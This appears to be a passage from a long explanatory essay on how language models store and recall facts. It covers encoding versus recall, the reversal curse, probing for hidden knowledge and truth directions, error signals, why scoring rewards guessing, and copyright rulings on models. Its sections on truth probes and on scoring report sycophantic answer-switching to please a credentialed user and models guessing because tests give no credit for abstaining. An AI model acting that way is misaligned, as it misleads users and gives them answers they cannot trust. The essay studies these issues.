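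### Could the passage give the answer away?

A model might complete the passage without having learned the fact, because the opening of the article gives the band's city, the year and the other members' names, which narrow down who the bassist could be. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by having Gemini 2.5 Pro pick only answers that were specific and hard to guess, and by excluding thinking from these tasks.

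Even when thinking is excluded, a model can infer an answer without writing down any steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas to Austin within a single prediction, and a stronger model could combine the clues in a passage in the same way. But Gemma 3 1B succeeded on at least one of the two tasks for only 14.3% of the facts, so fluency alone is not enough to infer the answer from most passages. Still, a model that knows more about Scottish bands can make better guesses about them. A stronger control would use facts that postdate the models' training data, as Cooper and colleagues did with novels. Until someone runs one, 95–98% is best read as the share of facts that these models can supply with a good deal of help.

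### Rare facts

Language models do badly on obscure facts, and Calderon and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is now recall. They compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, a gap of 21 points. Researchers have long known that models do badly on obscure facts, but have usually concluded that the models never stored them.

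The definitions could produce this pattern too. If success on one task is independent of success on the others, encoding rates of 99.5% and 94.5% correspond to success rates of about 93% and 77% per task. Requiring success on all four questions would widen that gap to 40 points. So the contrast between 5 and 21 is weak evidence that obscurity affects recall in particular, since obscurity could just as well make every task harder. Still, if guessing from the passage plays only a small part, the 94.5% encoding rate means that Gemini 3 Pro has stored something about nearly all the rare facts in this collection. Even these come from Wikipedia, and the model might have stored nothing about a fact from a local newspaper's archive.

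### The reversal curse

Comparing direct and reverse questions avoids this problem, because the same rule applies to both. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. The difference remained when the researchers included facts that the models did not encode, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

Berglund and colleagues had documented this weakness in 2024 as the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to produce A when asked about B. One proposed explanation is that models train by predicting each word from the text before it. In the article, "Love and Money" comes before "Bobby Paterson", so the loss at Paterson's name pushes the weights towards predicting the bassist from the band. The text before the band's name doesn't include Paterson's, so this sentence doesn't train the model to predict the band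 from Paterson. The model could still learn that link from another text that mentions Paterson first, which may be why GPT-5 answered the reverse questions for as many as 74% of the facts it encoded.

The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. Nine models did better on the reverse versions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. But a model could also answer without the reverse link, by checking for each band on the list whether Paterson was its bassist. That check uses the direct link, which the model learned from the article. The result is therefore also consistent with the models having learned the link in only one direction. Under either explanation, the model contains enough information to pick the right band from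 a list but cannot produce its name without one.

### Correct answers that a model never gives

The multiple-choice results compare two kinds of output. A different line of research compares a model's output with its activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product, and which label represented a musician. For each question they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it had not come up. They then scored every answer in several ways and calculated

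K = pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one ÷ all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

The external scores depend only on the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer or the probability that it calls a proposed answer correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations after it has read the question and the answer. If the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

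One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
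| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model was by far most likely to answer BMW, but the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. The probe's K was higher than the best external score's for all three models and all four types of question, by a relative average of 40%. The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama 3 8B, which was better at identifying correct answers when they were given to it.

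For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was correct. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues describe the model as knowing these answers perfectly. That is a strong phrase for a ranking, since the probe gave even Volvo Buses a score below 0.5, rating it more likely wrong than right.

The researchers trained the probe, so the probe itself may have supplied part of the answer. But they kept all 2,000 training questions out of the test, so it can't have memorised who makes the Volvo B58. A linear probe also can't store much general knowledge.

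The probe could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like. For every training question, the correct example matched the name in the questions' source database. The correct answers that the researchers added to the test came from the same database, while the wrong ones came from the model. A probe that had learned to prefer the database's style of naming would rank some of the added answers too high. The external scores had no comparable training. One control, based on the methods for testing probes, would be to train the same probe on a model that never learned the facts and see how well it performs.

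The improvement is more modest in practice. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among answers the model had produced, it was right for 23.7% of the questions, compared with 21.2% when the model simply took the most likely token at each step. Adding the correct answers that were missing from the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may be the same thing as what they call lost keys, since a model shown a passage like the one in training can produce answers that otherwise seem to be present only in its activations.

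### Learning a fact in more than one wording

Whether a model can retrieve a fact it encodes depends partly on how the training texts phrased it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies. A model trained on only one wording of each biography could learn to reproduce it and still fail to answer questions about the person. When the training texts described the same people in several ways, the model could answer.

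A likely explanation is that a fixed text lets the model predict a detail from the words just before it. If a person's birthplace always follows the name of their university, the model may use the university as its cue, and a question that gives only the person's name lacks that cue. Reordering and rewording the sentences makes such cues unreliable, so the person's name becomes the best predictor. The work on factual recall found that the middle layers usually add a person's attributes at the last token of the name.

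This does not conflict with the finding that GPT-5 and the other models did equally well on both wordings of a question, because Allen-Zhu and Li varied the training texts, whereas Calderon and colleagues varied the question. Popular facts appear on the web in hundreds of wordings, but an obscure fact may appear in only a few. So we would expect models to have more trouble recalling obscure facts than completing the passages they came from, although the results for rare facts aren't enough to confirm this on their own.

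Developers can help a model recall facts by adding paraphrases or generated questions and answers to the training data. Users can't change how a model learned a fact, but they can add some of the missing cues to their questions. For example, "Which Manchester band of the 1990s played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" contains more cues than a question that gives only the club's name.

### Thinking before answering

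Written reasoning can help models recall facts as well as do arithmetic, though it is less clear why, since recalling a bassist's name involves no steps to work out. When Calderon and colleagues switched thinking on, models trained to use it recalled about 42–64% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. The gains were largest where recall had been worst. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts improved by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

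With thinking, the share of questions these models answered correctly nearly every time also rose. This suggests that thinking does more than make answers more varied, which would make a correct answer turn up more often but would not make a model consistently right. Gemma 3, which has no special training in thinking, became less consistent when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, although it gave at least one correct answer to more questions.

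Thinking might also let a model work out a fact that it never stored. The researchers counter that thinking rescued only about 4–19% of the facts that models had not encoded. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a model may have failed just one of the four questions about an encoded fact, but it probably failed all four about a fact that it could not supply even with the passage. Thinking therefore has more to repair in the second case. The sample is also small, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts. Still, these questions need no chain of deductions, so better access to stored facts is the simpler explanation.

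*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) reports that reasoning helps models produce correct answers that they would otherwise practically never produce, and it identifies two mechanisms. One is extra computation. Every token that a model writes before its answer gives it another pass through its layers, which can help even if the words are uninformative. The other is priming, in which the model writes related facts that then act as cues. A model asked about the Boardwalk might first write that it was a club in Manchester and then list bands from the city, which makes "Oasis" much easier to predict.

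Priming is also a risk. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Favouring lines of reasoning without invented facts made the models more accurate. A false statement in a system's displayed reasoning is therefore a good reason to distrust its answer, even if the answer looks plausible.

Models also do not reason by default in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026) conclude this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* from tests of four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions, with and without an explicit request to think step by step, which is unnecessary in mathematics. They then used reinforcement learning to teach models to search their own knowledge better. The most useful reasoning for this purpose need not be logical, as long as it helps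 the model recall the fact.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall when a model answers without thinking first. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, May 2026) trained three open models to answer questions directly. Each model generated several answers to each question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then made the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly before and after training.

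| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The relative gain averages about 27% over the twelve combinations. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters also improved on Natural Questions, from 34.6% to 49.6%.

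The training cannot have taught the models the answers to the test questions, because the researchers removed every test question about a fact that was also in the training set. Learning what sort of answer each question set expects probably doesn't explain the gains either. Ordinary training on correct answers would teach that too, but it raised scores on Natural Questions by less than 3 points for two models and lowered them slightly for the third. The gains also carried over from one question set to another, except in combinations that involved SimpleQA.

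To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from the original models. Among the Natural Questions that these models had initially got wrong, the trained models now correctly answered about 52% of those for which 9 to 16 of the 128 answers had been correct, and 6–13% of those for which none had been. With one or two attempts, the trained models found as many correct answers as the originals did with 16 or 32, but with 256 attempts most of the difference disappeared. So the training mainly took correct answers that the models had been unlikely to give and made them the most likely.

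The failure on SimpleQA fits this account, since the models almost never answered its questions correctly and there was little to reward. Tan and colleagues' experiment with planted eight-digit numbers failed for the same reason. Yet the most useful training questions were those for which all 128 original answers were wrong. They made up only about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. Over many attempts during training, the model did produce some correct answers, and rewarding them made it more likely to produce them again.

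### Asking again, thinking or supplying a source

A user who gets a wrong answer usually can't tell whether the model lacks the fact or has failed to recall it. Asking the same question again is the least promising response. In *Inside-Out*, the most common of 1,000 answers was right for 22.0% of the questions, less than a percentage point better than the single most predictable answer. At least one of the 1,000 answers was right for 44% of the questions, but the user would have to know which one. Yang and colleagues also found that voting among 32 answers helped only slightly. If the answers keep changing, though, the user has a reason to doubt them.

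Asking from the other direction works better. Someone who suspects that the Boardwalk band was Oasis can ask where Oasis played their first gig, without mentioning the club. Most texts state the fact in this order. If the model then names the Boardwalk, that is better evidence than if it had agreed with a suggestion.

If a fact is likely to be in an encyclopaedia, a sensible next step is to have the model generate reasoning before it answers. This makes the answer slower and more expensive, and it helps much less if the fact is missing from the weights. In that case, the reasoning may only add better arguments for a guess.

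Supplying a source works whether the fact is missing or just hard to recall, because the model can take the answer from the prompt. The user can also check the answer against the source. Supplying one is the best choice for obscure or recent facts and wherever a mistake would be serious, although the model may still misread the text. The experiments with Wikipedia passages suggest that even a source without the answer can help, since models given those passages recalled facts that they missed when given only the question. A user who supplies only background material still has to check the answer elsewhere, because background can also help a model guess.

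## Does a model encode what is true and what it does not know?

Reasoning and background text can help a model recall a fact, but they don't settle which of two conflicting claims it should give. Plenty of web pages state that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Others explain that it isn't, and some mention only that people used to think so. A model that predicts all these pages well has to encode the claim, its denial and something about who believes it. The prompt then affects which of them comes out, as these invented examples illustrate:

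| Prompt | Likely continuation |
|---|---|
| Amazing facts for kids! The only human structure you can see from the Moon is | the Great Wall of China |
| Space myths, debunked. The Great Wall of China is | not visible from the Moon |
| My grandfather always insisted that from the Moon you could see | the Great Wall |

Each continuation is a good prediction of what such a page would contain. A chat model will usually deny the myth when asked a plain question about the Wall, because developers train these models to answer accurately. But it may repeat the myth when asked for a cheerful list of space facts, because that request resembles the pages on which the myth is common.

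TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, mostly about misconceptions, that tests whether models repeat them. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the false answers appear frequently in training data, and that larger models tended to be less truthful in the original study. We would expect this if larger models learn everything better, including popular errors. The original study used models from before chat training became common, so the trend may not hold for current systems.

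A model could reproduce myths and still mark them internally as false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why training might produce such a marker. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model can better predict a text's next claim by working out whether the text has been accurate so far. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false statements along a direction in its activations, which lowered its loss.

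### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers can look for a truth marker by training a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But people make mistakes, and there are some questions whose answers nobody can label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to find the marker without labels.

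They write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and run the model on both texts. From the activations of each "Yes" text they subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed by reading the last word. A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p_yes and p_no. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

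loss = (p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + (smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

The opening term is the consistency condition, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. A probe could meet this condition by always answering 0.5, so the other term rewards confidence. For the question of whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, some possible readings are:

| p_yes | p_no | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
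|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Swapping the last row's probabilities gives the same loss, so the method sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues evaluated the method using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten question sets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and an ordinary probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before each new one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt had made the model's answers worse, but the probe could still find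 the better ones. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

### What else fits the condition?

Hänni, writing for a team on the forum LessWrong, describes the method as writing down relations that truth satisfies and looking for something in the model that satisfies them too. He advises anyone who tries this to ask whether some more natural concept satisfies the same relations.

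Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that, for every yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe that detects only that property can reach zero loss. For example, a probe could set p_yes to 1 and p_no to 0 when a question contains the letter "k", and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly zero.

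The proof shows that such probes could exist, but training might still tend to produce the one that detects truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

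In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another experiment, the prompt only described Alice's general outlook, and nearly half the probes still learned her opinion on the topic concerned. The activations still separated positive from negative reviews when Alice's explicit opinion was present, but less prominently. The experiments therefore show a weakness of the search method rather than a loss of the model's information about the reviews.

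### Directions for truth and for common belief

Labels remove some of this ambiguity. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They defined a truth direction as

direction = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The researchers also added the truth direction to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and checked whether the model labelled each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". A score of 0 meant that the change had no effect, and a score of 1 meant that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or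 the reverse. With a direction learned from statements about cities and the negations of those statements, Llama 2 13B scored 0.85 when the change was meant to make false statements seem true, and 0.97 in the opposite case.

Negated statements help to show whether a probe detects truth or only plausibility, which a language model learns to judge in training. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B rates France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements, so the truth probes must use something more than plausibility. Still, moving the activations along the "probable text" direction changed the model's labels surprisingly often, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

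Popularity is harder to rule out. Nearly everyone who has a view on Paris's location is right, so a direction for "people generally accept this" would pass the same tests. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief. The Great Wall myth could separate them because it is widely believed but false.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some evidence that a model can encode what people of a past era believed separately from what is true. A probe was trained to separate claims those people believed from claims they would have rejected, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. The paper cautions that its truth probe might be detecting coherence or likelihood instead of truth, particularly for old beliefs that sound plausible.

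A probe with only two outcomes, true and false, also cannot show when a model has no information either way. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a probe can confidently label a statement true or false when it is neither for the model. A high reading for a claim about an unknown village is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned anything about the village.

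### Do truth probes work on new subjects?

If a model had one general marker of truth, a probe trained on statements about geography should also work on statements about arithmetic. The following studies score a probe by the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false statement higher.

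Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a probe detects truth depends heavily on the layer it reads. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it scored close to 0 on negated statements. It may have detected that Paris and France go together while ignoring the "not". In the middle layers it worked on both kinds of statement. For arithmetic, and for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities, truth became readable only in later layers, and the truth directions were less stable. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the directions, and could make a probe trained on one factual task work better on another.

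Model size also affects how well truth probes generalize. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes on Llama 2 7B failed to carry over to negated statements on any of six topics, while probes on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct succeeded on all six. Some early failures may therefore be due to weak models rather than a general weakness of truth probes.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of truths in Llama 3.3 70B, including definitions, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ordinary ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. They failed on sycophantic lies, where the model switched its answer because a user with impressive credentials preferred another, scoring only about 0.55. They also did badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went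 against the user's request.

A probe trained on all these cases together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, and a probe's failure to carry over to new cases doesn't prove that it is absent. But moving the activations along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while moving them along directions specific to one subject improved the answers. The model may hardly use the general direction, even though researchers can read it. Later training also affects how well probes carry over. Probes trained on factual and other truths scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat model.

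Rewording a statement can make its truth harder for a probe to detect. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, reversed the usual word order and translated statements into French and Spanish. True and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less like ordinary training text, even though they had trained new probes on the altered statements. This also happened for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Unrecognisable names might explain the effect of heavy typos, but not the effect of changing the word order.

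### Signals that an answer is wrong

Users care more about whether the model's own answers are correct than about statements a researcher wrote. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. The most useful activations were at the words that directly answer the question, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For general-knowledge questions on Mistral 7B, a probe scored 0.85 when it used activations from those words and 0.71 when it used the last token of the whole answer. The best score based on the model's output probabilities was 0.75.

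On tasks they weren't trained on, these probes seldom did better than the output probabilities. They carried over mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found little transfer except in factual recall. A company could therefore train a useful error detector for factual questions, but couldn't count on it to catch mistakes in mathematics.

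Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues later measured hidden knowledge of this kind.

Another set of probes predicted how a model's 30 answers to a question would vary. They scored 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying questions where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. A widespread misconception would tend to cause the second kind of error, which users are least likely to notice by asking again.

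Probes may track the model's current position more closely than the truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answers, froze it, and applied it again after the user replied. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) similarly argues that truth probes capture a model's internal belief, which can be wrong, and shows that their readings predict whether the model will retract an answer. On this view, a probe could reveal that a model is contradicting its own information, but not that it has learned the Great Wall myth as fact.

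### Recognising a name

Judging whether an answer is available is a separate task from judging the answer itself, and for questions about people and works, a model can start with whether it recognises the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to names the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to names it can't, such as those of unfamiliar athletes or films. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, but changing these features also altered whether the chat model refused to answer, so they infer that chat training reused an existing mechanism. The features also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry a name's attributes to the end of the prompt.

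Anthropic's March 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also produced the Dallas attribution graph, describes a circuit that fits these findings. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress it. The model answers "basketball" when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, because nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

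Such a circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but cannot recall the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Anthropic's explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a suitable title, and the remaining layers then supplied a plausible one. The model would have been more likely to refuse if the name had been completely unknown.

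A model can also get a fact wrong by using what it has learned about a well-known person. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has plenty of information linking Obama to Chicago, and it uses that link to produce the false answer. A model that gives Portland as the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston has no such link to use.

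To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and an unassociated error otherwise. In Llama 3 8B, correct answers and associated errors used the same parts of the model in much the same way. Methods for detecting errors scored about 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones.

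The same difference appeared when the team trained the model to refuse questions it would get wrong while still answering the ones it got right. It learned to refuse 82% of the questions that produced unassociated errors but only 33% of those that produced associated errors. These results suggest that the signals researchers have taken to indicate truth often indicate recall instead. Such a signal can show that a model has no information to draw on, but it is much less useful when the model draws on the wrong information.

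### Why guessing pays

Even a model with a reliable signal that it does not know an answer might still guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guessing. It traces some errors to pretraining, where a model cannot distinguish certain false statements from facts. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), argued that even under ideal conditions a model that predicts text well will generate some falsehoods. This claim concerns text prediction and leaves open whether a chat system could decline to answer.

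Kalai and colleagues think that errors persist because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the expected scores are

guess: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

"I don't know": 0

Over 100 such questions, a model that guesses gains 20 points on average and loses none for its 80 wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also shows that the best strategy under this rule is never to abstain, however small the chance of being right.

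If a wrong answer instead loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)c

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses c points, guessing has a positive expected score only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 9 points makes it worthwhile above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of established benchmarks because adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the main rankings unchanged.

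Test scores influence a model only if developers use them to choose models or training methods, which they have strong commercial reasons to do. The influence is more direct when developers also use the same scoring rule as a training reward. The reward that Yang and colleagues used to improve recall followed this rule, so it did not reward models for admitting that they lacked a fact.

### Wrong answers and needless refusals

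A model that refused every question would never state a falsehood, and would be useless. Suppose a user asks 1,000 questions and the model's confidence is accurate, so that it is right 75% of the time when its confidence is 75%. These are invented figures:

| Confidence | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 75% | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 55% | 200 | 110 | 90 |
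| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |

The developer can choose how confident the model must be before it answers. A refusal is needless if the model would have been right.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Refusals | Needless refusals | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 680 | 320 | 0 | 0 | 360 | −2,200 |
| Answer above 50% | 640 | 160 | 200 | 40 | 480 | −800 |
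| Answer above 90% | 380 | 20 | 600 | 300 | 360 | 200 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% prevents 140 errors but also withholds 260 correct answers. That is a bad trade for quiz questions but may well be a good one for drug doses, so no single threshold suits every user. Developers could also have the model give its best guess and state its confidence, which would let the user decide whether to rely on it.

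All of this requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy. If the model were right on only 80% of the questions in the top group, it would give 80 wrong answers under the stricter rule instead of 20, and that rule's score in the last column would fall from 200 to −400. Associated errors are a likely source of such overconfidence, because the model produces them in much the same way as correct answers.

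Training can move a model along this trade-off. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" earns r, then answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tuned the reward for abstaining in several models. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Training a model on examples of abstention beforehand could also help it decline when it should, if done carefully.

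Search gives a model an alternative to both guessing and refusing. Suppose a search finds the right answer 90% of the time, the model declines to answer otherwise, and the delay costs the user the equivalent of 0.1 points. Searching is then worth 0.8 points. With a penalty of 1 for errors, answering from the weights is worth more only if the model's confidence is above 90%. The model should therefore answer the 400 questions in the top group directly and search for the other 600. On average, it would give 920 right answers and 20 wrong ones and decline 60 questions, which is far better than either threshold without search. With a penalty of 9, it should search unless its confidence is above 98%. (Real searches may do worse on obscure questions, which are the ones that need them most.)

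It is hard to decide when a model should search. A model that searched only for obscure names, and answered from its weights about famous ones, would still make many errors. In Cheang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, the model was right only 52% of the time about names in the most popular third of their scale, measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. Another 34% of its answers were unassociated errors, which an internal signal could often detect and so trigger a search. The remaining 14% were associated errors, where the model's activations are similar to those for correct answers, so neither the name's fame nor the internal signal would reliably trigger a search.

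## Does a model that encodes a text or a person's data contain it?

Courts and regulators have had to decide whether a model contains a text or somebody's personal details, because legal duties depend on the answer. Copyright law restricts copying, so a company whose model contains a protected text may need the author's permission. Data protection law gives people rights over information about them, such as having it corrected or erased.

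Copyright covers the form of expression, so it protects the lyrics of an Oasis song but not the fact that the band first played at the Boardwalk. A model that outputs that fact in new wording infringes no copyright. Data protection law covers facts in any wording if they relate to an identifiable living person. A former drummer's home address is personal data whether the model learned it from a fan site or a court record, so a model that reproduces none of its training text can still hold personal data.

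### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. GEMA argued that the models' parameters stored the lyrics. OpenAI replied that the models reflected statistical patterns in the whole dataset, and that users were responsible for what the models wrote.

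The Regional Court in Munich decided mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost exactly in response to simple questions such as "What is the chorus of the song [title]?" The court concluded that the lyrics were in the model, because the matching passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence. It held that storing a work as probability values can still be copying, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were.

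The court drew the same inference that researchers draw when they extract text from a model, and the inference is sound as long as ChatGPT did not find the lyrics by searching the web. The court was also right not to require proof of where in the model the lyrics were stored, since researchers often cannot locate even a simple fact. Requiring that proof would defeat almost every claim, even against a model that could recite a whole novel.

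OpenAI also relied on the European Union's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works for automated analysis. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the judges limited the exception to temporary analysis and excluded lasting copies inside a model. Commentators disagree about whether the exception still covers training. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reads the judgment as applying it to the preparation of training data but not to training itself. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) concludes that it covers training as long as the model does not memorise the works. On that reading, a developer may not know whether its training was lawful until it has tested the finished model.

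OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported in April that the company thinks the court misunderstood how models work and that they do not store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. That claim is fair for most training texts but harder to accept for lyrics that a user can get by asking for them.

### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned.

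The court therefore had to decide only whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Getty argued that the weights were a transformed version of its photographs. Stability answered that the weights held statistical relationships, from which nobody could reconstruct the originals. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the judge reasoned that an infringing copy must at some time have contained or stored a copy of the work, and that this model never had.

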